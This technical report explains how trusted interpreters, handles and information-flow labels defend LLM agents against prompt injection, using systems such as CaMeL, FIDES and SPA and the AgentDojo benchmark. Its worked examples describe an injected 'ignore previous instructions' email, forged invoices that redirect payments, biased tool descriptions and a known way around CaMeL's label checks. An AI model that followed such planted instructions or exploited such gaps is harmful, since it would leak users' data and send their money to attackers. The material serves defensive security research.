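# Trusted interpreters for model-generated plans: how a host runtime holds variables, controls steps, checks tool calls and logs execution

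## Why a fixed program stands between the model and its tools

A trusted interpreter is an ordinary computer program that executes plans written by a language model. The model, called the planner, turns a user's request into a plan, a short program of tool calls, branches and loops. A tool is any function that lets software look at or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox search or a bank payment. The host runtime consists of the interpreter, a store for the values that tools return, a set of policy checks, the connections to the tools and a log. Given the same plan, policy and tool results, the interpreter does the same thing every time. The design is mainly a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in data so that a model reading it will follow them.

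### The agent loop and its weak point

Most agents have no fixed program between the model and its tools. They run in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop and presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that adds checks to it. The application sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a structured request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the application parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer.

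The application, not the model, runs the tools, so it can check each call and refuse to run it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results start out as separate messages, but the application joins them into one string before each query to the model. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

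In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. Once the mail tool returns the emails, that sentence is in the same string as the user's request, and the model's next output depends on both. If that output is a tool call that sends mail to the attacker, it has the same form as a call the user wanted, and the application runs it.

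Training models to ignore planted text and scanning tool results for it both make a successful attack less likely, but neither rules it out. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls scanning an arms race in which attackers find a way around each new detector. Users can instead be asked to approve each action, but in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) expected them to learn to click "OK" as fast as they could, which would make the approval step useless as a protection.

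### Changed steps and changed values

The Project X attack changes which steps run, but an attacker can also leave the steps unchanged. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which describes a system of the same name, gives a banking example in which the agent performs exactly the sequence of actions the user intended but sends the money to an account the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't need to write any instructions. They can forge an invoice with the wrong account number, which an injection detector cannot distinguish from a real invoice.

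A defence that stops an injection from changing an agent's steps can therefore still let it change the values those steps use, and simple defences only partly protect the steps. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and withheld the rest. Attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of their test cases, compared with roughly half with no defence. A user who wants a summary of their mail needs only a tool that reads mail, so an injected instruction to send mail fails because the agent has no tool for sending it. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that pays a bill needs a payment tool, which an injection could also use. They also warn that a stricter design, in which the planner never reads tool results, would still fail against an injection that aims only to alter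 one result, such as text in a hotel listing that makes any model reading it recommend that hotel.

The usual remedy for changed values is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. It records where each value came from and restricts where it may go. A source is a place where data enters, such as a mailbox or a web page. A sink is a tool argument or an output through which a value can have an effect or leave the system. Each value carries a label for its integrity (how far the system may trust it) and its confidentiality (who may see it). Girrens and Wang take the confidentiality rule from the 1973 Bell–LaPadula model, under which sensitive data should not flow to a destination without authority to receive it. The integrity rule comes from Biba's 1977 model, under which low-trust data should not influence actions that require higher trust.

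Confidentiality and trust are independent properties. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. A private mailbox is both confidential and untrusted, because the user wants nobody else to read it but anybody can write to it. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

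### From the reference monitor to the two-model pattern

Operating-system designers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they had to handle requests from untrusted programs to read and write files. Their answer was the reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks requests against a fixed policy and allows or blocks them. Every request must pass through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

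The code that runs the tool calls would make a much better reference monitor than the language model. Every call already passes through this code, and it can apply a rule about where a value came from without interpreting the value. A language model would be a poor monitor because nobody can analyse its behaviour completely. It would also take the text it has to check as input, so an attacker could use that text to tamper with it.

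Willison's April 2023 proposal splits the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and may call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison advises developers to assume that the quarantined model may go rogue at any moment. A Controller, which is "regular software, not a language model", sits between the two models.

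Take a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The privileged model requests a fetch and assigns the result to the name $VAR1. The Controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The Controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests a display of $VAR2, and the Controller puts the words on the user's screen.

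The privileged model has worked only with handles, which are variable names that stand in for values, and has not read the email or the summary. Willison allowed an exception for output that the Controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. The privileged model may see that output directly.

He called his own idea "pretty bad" in the post. He worried that developers would have to build a lot of extra machinery, and that one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would make all of it useless. He also saw that a summary could still persuade a user to paste private data into a hostile website.

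The pattern Willison described also lets the privileged model have the Controller send a message to whatever address $VAR2 holds, even if that address came from a hostile email. In April 2025 he added a note that a Google DeepMind paper had found a potential flaw in his proposal and described a more evolved system, CaMeL. Girrens and Wang write that CaMeL's privileged model translates the user's request into code and never sees the values that arise when the code runs. Each value carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it, and CaMeL checks tool calls against those records using policies written for each tool.

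Several other designs followed within about a year and a half. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applied general patterns to ten kinds of application, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. FIDES keeps the agent loop, querying the model again after tool results arrive. It hides a result behind a variable when showing it to the model would restrict which tools the agent may call next. Garby and colleagues built labels into LLMbda, a small programming language whose security theorems a proof checker has verified. SPA fixes the most in advance. Its planner runs once per request, before any tool runs, and its interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder the plan's steps.

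### What the attacker can reach

These guarantees hold only against a stated attacker, which the papers define in much the same way. The user's request and the deployer's configuration are trusted, but tool outputs are not. In Costa and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some calls, but cannot see what passes between the application and the model.

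Girrens and Wang allow for a stronger attacker, who may fully control a third-party tool. Such a tool can return anything, and its name and description can bias the planner towards choosing it. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so the assumptions behind FIDES don't hold when a deployer installs tools from unknown third parties. SPA deals with malicious descriptions only in an optional mode that hides them from the planner.

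Trusting the user's request also means trusting any text the user pastes into it. Willison pointed out in 2023 that if this text comes from a web page, any injection in it arrives with the user's own authority. The threat model also does not cover mistakes by the planner. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread intentions and make needless calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can look much like those of an attack.

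### An invoice, a payment and a message

In an example invented for this report, a user types, "Find Acme's latest invoice in my mail. If it is under £500, pay it to Acme's saved account and tell Dana." The deployer's policy treats mail as untrusted and private. The list of saved payees is also private, but it is trusted because the user maintains it. The payment tool may receive private data but requires trusted inputs. Dana may not read the user's mail.

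Suppose an email that looks like Acme's invoice also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to another address. In an agent loop, that instruction can change the next step, but it can't change a plan that the planner finished before the email was opened. Or suppose the email announces new bank details. The user asked for the saved account, so a correct plan takes the account number from the payee list. If a faulty plan took it from the email instead, the payment tool's policy would block the payment.

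The rules work as hoped so far, but the amount also comes from the invoice, and so does the answer to whether it is under £500. Both are untrusted, and the payment tool requires trusted inputs, so the policy, applied strictly, blocks the honest task along with the fraudulent one. A deployer could defend this refusal because the saved account determines only who gets the money, not how much. Anyone who can fake a plausible invoice for £499 can make the user pay a bill that Acme never issued.

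Messages to Dana can also leak private information. Telling her that Acme's £430 invoice has been paid reveals a figure from the user's private mail. She can infer even from a bare "done" that the mailbox held an invoice for less than £500.

### AgentDojo

Most measurements of these systems come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in June 2024. It simulates applications whose contents change as an agent acts on them. Its 97 user tasks fall into four suites: 40 in an office workspace with mail, calendar and files, 21 in the chat service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. One banking task, similar to the Acme request, requires the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it.

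Each suite also has injection tasks, which are goals for the attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in its suite, which gave 629 security cases. Version 1.2.2, which Girrens and Wang use, has 949, and all of the increase is in the workspace suite, which grew from 240 cases to 560. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the injected text is placed inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, where an outsider's text would naturally appear. Fixed functions then check the state of the simulated applications, for example whether the money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

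The benchmark has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Girrens and Wang run the "tool knowledge" attack against SPA, using a ready-made option in the software package from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. In their definition, the adversary has the correct sequence of tool calls for the target task. The injection can therefore name the functions to call, such as one that reads the calendar and then one that sends an email, whereas a cruder injection would only describe a goal.

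The wording of such attacks greatly affects how often they succeed. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' comparisons, a message posing as an important note from the user succeeded against GPT-4o in 57.7% of cases, and a plain order to ignore previous instructions in 5.4%. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as easily as a strong defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) supports this criticism by testing a defence without an interpreter, in which a second model reads each tool result and removes anything suspicious. With GPT-4o, this filter reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, the same as CaMeL's published figure, and its benign utility was 74.1% against CaMeL's 53.6%. The comparison is loose because the team could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. The filter does not guarantee protection against the next injection, and the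 paper also introduces a stronger attack, which rewrites its injections in response to feedback, because the standard attacks miss failures. A success rate of zero on AgentDojo's standard attacks is thin evidence for an interpreter, since those attacks do not distinguish a filter that happens to work from a rule that has to hold.

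## The language a plan may be written in

Before a plan runs, a checker can examine only the plan's text. For each tool call, it must determine where every argument comes from and which decisions lead to the call. In an ordinary programming language, this is often impossible without running the program, because programs can reassign variables, pass functions as arguments and execute strings as code. Designers therefore have to choose how much of a programming language to give the planner. A small language lets the checker determine more before the plan runs, but the planner can't express everything a user might ask for.

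Girrens and Wang chose a very small language for SPA. A plan is an object in JSON, a standard text format for lists and named fields. They wanted a checker to trace data through a plan without running it, and they wanted models to write valid plans reliably, which favours a few uniform kinds of step. JSON also works with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a given format. Reliability matters a lot because SPA ends the request if the planner's output is not a valid plan, without asking for a correction.

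### SPA's six kinds of step

- `retrieve` loads a result that SPA stored during an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool and gives the result a name. No other kind of step can change anything outside the runtime.
- `q-llm` sends values and a prompt to the quarantined model and names the reply, which must fit a form declared in the plan.
- `display` shows text and values to the user.
- `condition` tests something and runs one of two branches.
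- `loop` runs a group of steps once for each item in a collection.

An argument can be a literal (such as 500 or "Acme"), a named value, a field inside a named value, or a list or object built from these. The language has no arithmetic, text templates or function definitions. A condition uses one of eight operators: six comparisons (equal, not equal, less than, at most, greater than, at least), a test for whether a collection contains a value, and `exists`, which checks that a value isn't null. There is no "and" or "or", so the planner has to put one condition inside another to require both, and write the same action in two places to accept either.

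A SPA plan can't add up two invoices, so a tool or the quarantined model must do the addition, and the model may get the sum wrong. A loop can't keep a running total either, because names created inside it disappear when it ends. In return, every loop ends, because the language has no recursion and no way to repeat steps until some condition holds. An attacker who controls the collection a loop iterates over can still decide how many times it runs.

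### The invoice request as a plan

Here is the Acme request as a SPA plan. It uses SPA's structure and field names, but the tools and wording are invented for this example.

```json
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "search_mail",
   "inputs": {"query": "Acme invoice"},
   "output": "mail",
   "intent": "Find Acme's invoices",
   "output_semantics": "Matching emails with their dates"},

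  {"type": "q-llm",
   "inputs": {"emails": {"var": "mail"}},
   "prompt": "Find the latest invoice from Acme in these emails. Return the amount due in pounds and the account number printed on it.",
   "output_schema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "amount": {"type": "number"},
       "account": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["amount", "account"],
     "additionalProperties": false},
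   "output": "invoice",
   "intent": "Read the latest invoice",
   "output_semantics": "Amount and account on the invoice"},

  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "get_saved_payee",
   "inputs": {"name": "Acme"},
   "output": "payee",
   "intent": "Look up Acme's saved account",
   "output_semantics": "Acme's entry in the payee list"},

  {"type": "condition",
   "predicate": {
     "op": "lt",
     "left": {"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["amount"]}},
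     "right": 500},
   "true_branch": [
     {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "send_payment",
      "inputs": {
        "account": {"attr": {"var": "payee", "path": ["account"]}},
        "amount": {"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["amount"]}}},
      "output": "receipt",
      "intent": "Pay the invoice",
      "output_semantics": "Payment confirmation"},
     {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "send_message",
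      "inputs": {"to": "Dana", "body": "I have paid Acme's latest invoice."},
      "output": "sent",
      "intent": "Tell Dana",
      "output_semantics": "Delivery confirmation"},
     {"type": "display",
      "items": ["Paid to Acme's saved account. Account on the invoice: ",
                {"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["account"]}}]}],
   "false_branch": [
     {"type": "display",
      "items": ["Not paid: the invoice is for £500 or more."]}]}
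]}
```

The payment step takes the amount from `invoice` and the account from `payee`. The account number on the invoice goes only to the user's screen, where the user can compare it with the saved one. A faulty plan that paid the account on the invoice would have `invoice` in place of `payee`, and a program can detect that one-word difference without any knowledge of invoices.

The message to Dana is fixed text because a plan can't insert a number into a sentence. To tell her the amount, the planner would have to add another `q-llm` step to write the message. Every `tool` and `q-llm` step must also include an `intent` and an `output_semantics` note. The planner writes both before any data arrives, and SPA includes them in later requests so the planner can recognise a stored result without reading it.

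This plan's declared form requires an amount, so the quarantined model has to return a number even if the mailbox contains no invoice from Acme. SPA's instructions to the planner recommend a safer pattern, in which the form includes a yes-or-no field called `found` and allows the invoice to be null. The plan would then test `found` in an outer condition before testing the amount.

### What SPA checks before a plan runs

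SPA first checks the plan's structure. Required fields and notes must be present, conditions may use only the eight permitted operators, and references to stored results may appear only in `retrieve` steps. A plan can use a name only after a step has created it, and can create each name only once along any path through the plan. The two branches of a condition may create the same name, since only one of them runs. Names created inside a branch or a loop don't exist outside it. If the Acme plan sent Dana the payment receipt in a step after the condition, SPA would reject the plan, because `receipt` exists only inside the branch that pays.

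These rules make each name stand for a single value wherever the plan can use it, so a checker can trace an argument back to its source by reading the plan. They don't ensure that the plan does what the user wanted. If the planner moved the fixed message to Dana outside the condition, the plan would still be well formed, and Dana would hear that the invoice had been paid even when it hadn't.

Some errors appear only while the plan is running. SPA checks whether a tool's arguments have the expected form when the tool is called, and a reference to a missing field also fails then. If the messaging tool needed a numeric user ID, "Dana" would cause an error after the payment had already gone out. A well-formed plan must also pass a separate check of its labels. Under the strict policy described earlier, the Acme plan would fail this check because its amount comes from untrusted mail.

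### Named states and jumps

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a language much closer to Python. A plan in the Soteria system consists of named states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, may update variables, and ends with a `goto` that names the next state. When a state has several outgoing transitions, guards (conditions on the data collected so far) determine which one the plan may take. Final states are either accepting (the task succeeded) or halting (the plan couldn't safely continue). A plan for the Acme request might have states called SEARCH, READ, CHECK_AMOUNT, PAY and TELL, and final states called DONE and NOT_PAID.

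Soteria's variables have declared types, stay visible in every state and can change value. Conditions can use ordinary Python expressions, including arithmetic, "and" and "or". A plan can ask a model for a judgement and set a requirement that the answer must meet. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a model chooses flights, and the plan requires that it choose at least one and that every chosen flight have enough seats for the passengers. SPA's declared forms can require a list of flights but can't require that each flight have enough seats.

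The language also supports checks on the order of steps. In another example, a plan looks up an airline reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if the answer is 24 hours or less. The plan doesn't confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, which the airline's policy also requires. Soteria detects the missing step and rejects the plan before any tool runs. SPA's structural check would accept an equivalent plan because it is well formed. Soteria can catch the omission only because someone has written the airline's policy as formal rules, 24 of them for this benchmark.

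Plans are harder to check when their variables can change value. In SPA, `payee` means the same thing throughout the plan, whereas a Soteria variable may hold a saved account in one state and an account from an email in the next. Soteria therefore records which tools contributed to each variable's current value, and checks each tool call using the record as it stood when that call took place. The record identifies the contributing tools but not their individual calls, so if a plan looked up saved accounts for both Acme and another supplier, a rule requiring the account to come from the payee list would accept either one. A second rule would have to require that the payee's name match the supplier on the invoice.

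Soteria also restricts `goto` by rejecting any plan that can return to an earlier state, because its verifier needs a finite set of paths. Plans repeat work with a separate `for_each` action. Even without cycles, the verifier may fail to prove that a correct plan is safe, and this is more likely for large plans.

Soteria reduces the problem with sub-plans, which are reusable plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking. The verifier relies on a sub-plan's stated requirements and guarantees and doesn't examine its steps again. In tests by He and colleagues on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted retries when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write everything as a single plan. Sub-plans also shortened the typical plan from 11 states to 8. So a richer language need not make plans harder to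 verify if the additions let the planner write less.

### Plans that are whole programs

LLMbda is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs define functions and apply them to values, including other functions. Garby and colleagues add numbers, text and records, along with operations on a conversation with a model. A program can send a message, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or fork it, which means running some steps on a temporary copy and then restoring the original. An ordinary function can fork the conversation, clear the copy, ask a question about untrusted text and return the answer, so the language needs no special step for the quarantined model.

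LLMbda can express retry loops and other recursive programs that SPA can't, but its most important addition is that a program can run code it receives from a model. This code may not exist until the program is running, so no checker can read the whole program in advance. Garby and colleagues compare this to JavaScript's `eval` function, which also runs code created during execution. LLMbda therefore checks its labels during execution. This suits generated code, but LLMbda may detect a forbidden payment only after earlier steps have had effects. Garby and colleagues leave the analysis of plans before execution to future work.

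An unfamiliar language is also harder for models to write. In one published run, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a factorial function that LLMbda could parse, even though its prompt summarized the syntax. SPA would have ended the request after the first failure. Garby and colleagues consider it a disadvantage that their language is new, whereas CaMeL's planner writes Python.

CaMeL's generated code can set variables, branch and loop in ways that models have practised on a great deal of existing code. Garby and colleagues show how that freedom can defeat a check that follows only the steps that actually run. Suppose a program starts with two flags, both set to true:

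1. If the user's bank balance is above some threshold, it sets the first flag to false.
2. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second flag to false.
3. If the second flag is still true, it emails an outsider.

The outsider gets an email only if the balance is above the threshold. In that case the program skips the assignment in the second step, so CaMeL never marks the second flag as secret and allows the email. SPA's language can't express this program, because a branch can't change a name that exists outside it. The same paper reports that CaMeL treats untrusted values as trusted once the code inserts them into a text string. SPA has no string templates, so its checker doesn't have to handle that case.

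A small language doesn't prevent every problem of this kind. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off, the model twice wrote a loop that read instructions from the file and had a branch for each tool the instructions might require. The code was fixed before the agent opened the file, but the file's contents determined which tools ran, so the attacker could still choose the agent's actions.

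SPA's grammar allows a similar plan. A `q-llm` step can turn the file into a list of actions, and a loop can test each one and call the matching tool. In Girrens and Wang's tests without label checks, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all on this task. Text from the file passed through the quarantined model into tools that should have received trusted inputs, causing three unauthorised transfers and a password change. The label checks blocked all four attacks. The restricted grammar still helped by letting SPA trace the path from the file to the payment before anything ran.

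### Planning without the installed tools' descriptions

The planner normally reads the descriptions of all installed tools before it writes the first step, whatever language the plan is in. A malicious description can therefore influence the plan even if the planner never sees mail or web pages. Suppose the user installs a currency converter, and its developer has written in the description that agents must call it before every payment. The planner might add the converter to the Acme plan and pass it the payment amount, even though the whole task is in pounds.

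Girrens and Wang call SPA's optional mode for hiding these descriptions abstract mode, and adapted the idea from an earlier system called ACE. It works in three stages:

1. A model reads the user's request and invents descriptions of the tools that the task seems to need. For the Acme request, these might be a mail search, a payee lookup, a payment and a message.
2. The planner writes the plan as if those tools existed.
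3. SPA looks for an installed tool to match each invented tool in the plan. It selects a few candidates with similar descriptions, and for each one a model tries to write two short functions. One converts the plan's arguments into the form that the installed tool expects, and the other converts the result back.

The model in the third stage must match tools by purpose, so a tool that reads data can't replace one that changes it. SPA treats the conversion functions as untrusted and runs them in a restricted interpreter. It also checks the values against their declared forms before and after each conversion. If any invented tool has no match, SPA ends the request before running the plan. Most abstract-mode runs in Girrens and Wang's tests ended this way.

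In abstract mode, the planner never sees the converter's claim, so the claim can't prompt it to add that step. The matching model does read the descriptions of installed tools, so a malicious payment tool's description can still make it look like a good match for a payment step that the task needs. But the description can't add steps to the plan, and it can't affect how the model adapts another tool, because the model looks at one installed tool at a time.

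The first stage also depends on the request to indicate which tools the task needs. The Acme request does this fairly well, but a request to follow the instructions in a file doesn't, because the tools needed depend on the file's contents. In abstract mode, SPA has to choose the tools before opening the file.

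## How the runtime stores values and keeps them from the model

When a plan runs, its tools return real emails and account numbers, which the runtime has to store. Costa and colleagues turned Willison's idea of giving the model only handles into two short algorithms for FIDES. Because FIDES queries its planner again after every tool result, it has to keep values hidden throughout the conversation. SPA's planner finishes before the first tool runs, so SPA faces this problem only between requests.

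### A fresh name for each result

The simpler algorithm keeps two things between queries: the conversation, and a memory that maps names to values. What it does depends on what arrives:

1. A message from the user goes into the conversation, and the runtime queries the model.
2. A tool result goes into memory under a new name. Only the name goes into the conversation, and the runtime queries the model again.
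3. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime replaces each name in the arguments with the value from memory and makes the call.
4. When the model gives a final answer, the run ends.

If a user asks for the top three emails in a mailbox to be sent to someone on Slack, the planner calls the mail tool and gets back the variable name `#read_emails_0`. It then calls the messaging tool with `#read_emails_0` as the message. An instruction hidden in one of the emails will reach the person on Slack without passing through the planner.

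The variable names in Costa and colleagues' tests were long. Each included the tool, the call number and, where relevant, a list position and a field, so that the model could tell what it was handling. Constrained decoding could stop a model from producing a name that doesn't exist, but the tested version relied on written instructions never to invent or alter names. GPT-4o still confused some names, which caused tasks to stall or fail.

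A planner that works only with names can complete a task only if the same sequence of calls and the same final answer would be right whatever the data contained. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is data-dependent, because the planner can't choose the calls until it knows what is on the list. They count about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, but only 5% of its workspace tasks.

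### HIDE and EXPAND

Hiding every result also keeps harmless information from the planner. FIDES therefore uses labels to decide what to hide. The conversation has a label of its own, the context label, which combines the labels of everything the planner has read so far. It normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns something, a function called HIDE compares the two labels:

```
HIDE(result):
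  if the result's label is more restrictive than the context label:
      create a fresh name
      store the result and its label under that name
      show the planner the name
  otherwise, if the result is an object or a list:
      apply HIDE to each part
  otherwise:
      show the planner the result
```

"More restrictive" here means less trusted, more confidential, or both. A tool can label a whole result or each field separately, so HIDE may conceal an entire record or a single field. Either way, the context label does not change, so the planner can still call tools that require a trusted context.

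If the runtime hides only some of the data, the planner may make a poor decision from what it can see. In AgentDojo's banking suite, for example, a transaction's amount and date are trusted but its subject line isn't. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading any of the hidden subject lines. The context was still trusted, so no policy blocked the change.

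The structure of a result also reveals information to the planner. Another task asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES's simpler variant hid the channels' names and the messages, but the planner could see that one channel's list of messages was empty. It passed the handle for that channel's name to the tool that adds users. Anyone who could post in these channels could have changed the planner's choice without writing any instructions. Field names can reveal information too. In a travel task, the handle for some hotel reviews includes the hotel's name, because the tool used that name as a field. The user had typed the name in that case, but a tool that took its field names from a web page would put outside text directly into the conversation.

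*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, reveals much less to the planner. Its handles are opaque, and its runtime returns the same acknowledgement after every executed tool call, regardless of the outcome or the number of values produced. A planner under those rules couldn't have found the empty channel by looking at the list.

EXPAND reverses HIDE. When the planner requests a call, EXPAND replaces each variable name with the stored value and attaches that value's label. The choice of tool and any literal arguments get the label of the context in which the planner produced them. One call can therefore combine a trusted choice of tool, a trusted recipient and an untrusted message body. A deployer can require the recipient to be trusted while letting the body come from a web search. Without variables, the same label would cover the whole call, and one untrusted web page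 would be enough to block it.

The tested version was simpler than the algorithm. It hid values based only on their integrity labels, leaving confidentiality to the policy checks, and it labelled fields only one level deep.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES by default replaces every untrusted tool result with a reference, such as `var_` followed by an identifier. In Microsoft's example, a tool packs the title, body and author of a GitHub issue into one item with one label, so the main model gets a single reference in place of all three. Microsoft says the drawbacks are a second model call and an agent that works from summaries instead of the original text.

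This protection depends on the people who write the tools labelling the results. If they forget, the framework treats the results as trusted and public without any warning, and the model reads them in full. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That seems the safer default, since a missing label would then make the agent somewhat less useful rather than remove the protection.

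### Questions for the quarantined model

To find the amount on the invoice, the planner in FIDES calls a tool named `query_llm` with a question, the names of the variables to read and a format for the answer. The runtime puts the variables' real values into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply in a new variable. The reply inherits the restrictions of the context and of every variable the model read.

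Constrained decoding can make the quarantined model's output match the declared schema as it is generated. In SPA, the model provider does this, and the runtime validates each value against the schema, including tool results. Girrens and Wang also require the planner to make every field of an object mandatory and forbid any others. The model therefore can't add a field that the schema doesn't list, and a compromised tool can't return data in an unexpected structure. If a value doesn't match the schema, SPA ends the request.

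None of this guarantees that the value is true. A form that asks for a number and an account will accept £420 and an attacker's account just as it would accept the real details. An attacker can also use the planted text to tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES wouldn't prevent this under its usual policies.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case with a worse outcome. A plan reads Alice's private notes and an email from an attacker, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without an injection, the model would base the reply on the email alone. An injection in the email makes it quote the notes, and the plan sends them. The attacker hasn't added or changed any tool calls. Handles keep the email away from the planner, but they can't stop this reply. In a second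 version, the interpreter tags the notes as private and passes that tag on to any answer based on them. A check on outgoing messages can then use the tag to stop the reply without examining what it contains.

### Why the planner may see one bit

Sometimes the planner needs a variable's value to choose its next step. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent must read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. FIDES provides a tool called `inspect`, which puts a variable's value into the conversation and adds its label to the context label. Inspecting the emails themselves would expose the planner to any injection in them, so it has the quarantined model produce a yes-or-no answer and inspects that. It also has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a second variable, which it passes to the calendar tool by name.

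FIDES adds a type to each label so that a policy can distinguish these cases. It orders the types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean through an enumeration (a choice from a fixed list) to a string. A Boolean carries one bit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so eight options carry at most three. A string has no fixed limit, and 100 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet can carry 600 bits.

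The answer to a yes-or-no question from the planner can't contain an instruction. An attacker who controls the email can at most choose between two courses that the planner was ready to take. With free text, the attacker could write something the planner hadn't anticipated, including an order to forward the mailbox. A policy may therefore let a consequential action depend on an untrusted Boolean but not on an untrusted string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies a similar rule to two agents. The quarantined agent may pass on values of certain types, such as an enumeration, but never free text. The application's designer decides which of the permitted types to use.

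Costa and colleagues say only that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to an injection. One bit can still do harm, as in the Acme request, where it decides whether money leaves the user's account. Ten yes-or-no answers can together steer the planner towards any of 1,024 outcomes, but under FIDES's rule for combining labels, ten Booleans together still have the type Boolean. A deployer who wants to limit an attacker's total influence would have to count the inspections separately.

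The type also affects what HIDE conceals after an inspection. HIDE conceals only what is more restrictive than the context, so a planner that has read one untrusted email would be shown the next one in full. If the planner has read only an untrusted Boolean, HIDE still keeps the next email out of the conversation, because text is more restrictive than a Boolean.

The published scores don't test the one-bit limit, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they measured. They found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The planner specified the type of answer it expected, but nothing forced the quarantined model to return that type.

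### The invoice request, step by step

The table below follows the Acme request through FIDES. The example is constructed, and it uses short names in place of FIDES's long ones and adds numbers to the types. The invoice is for £420 and gives an attacker's account. Each row shows what a step adds to the variable table, so the full table after any step is all the rows up to that point. Step 6 adds no variable and changes only what the planner can see.

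| Step | Name | Value | Label | Planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mail | `mail` | Email with an invoice for £420, an account ending 9931 and an order to forward the mailbox | untrusted, private, text | `mail` |
| 2. Look up the saved payee | `payee` | Acme's account, ending 2207 | trusted, private, text | `payee` |
| 3. Ask for the amount due | `amount` | 420 | untrusted, private, number | `amount` |
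| 4. Ask for the account on the invoice | `printed` | The attacker's account, ending 9931 | untrusted, private, text | `printed` |
| 5. Ask whether `amount` is under 500 | `under_500` | true | untrusted, private, Boolean | `under_500` |
| 6. Inspect `under_500` | `under_500` | true | untrusted, private, Boolean | true |
| 7. Pay, if the policy allows it | `receipt` | £420 paid to the account ending 2207 | untrusted, private, text | `receipt` |
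| 8. Tell Dana, if the policy allows it | `sent` | Confirmation of delivery | untrusted, private, text | `sent` |

The planner receives only one fact from the mailbox, that the amount is under £500. It never receives the amount itself, the accounts or the instruction to forward the mailbox. At step 7, EXPAND supplies the saved account with a trusted label and the amount with an untrusted one. If the planner used `printed` instead of `payee`, EXPAND would supply the attacker's account, but with the untrusted label from step 4, so a check on that argument could still refuse the payment.

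The order of the steps matters because the result of a tool call inherits the label of the context in which the planner requested it. If the planner inspected `under_500` before looking up the payee, the saved account would come back with an untrusted label, even though no outsider had touched the payee list. The planner should therefore fetch everything it needs from trusted sources before it inspects anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) includes similar advice in the planner's instructions. They tell the planner to work out which tools it will need, and what those tools require, before it opens a variable, and to use the quarantined model instead of opening one wherever possible.

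Inspection also has a drawback for confidentiality. The context is private from step 6 onwards, so the message to Dana is private too, even if it contains only "I have paid Acme's latest invoice."

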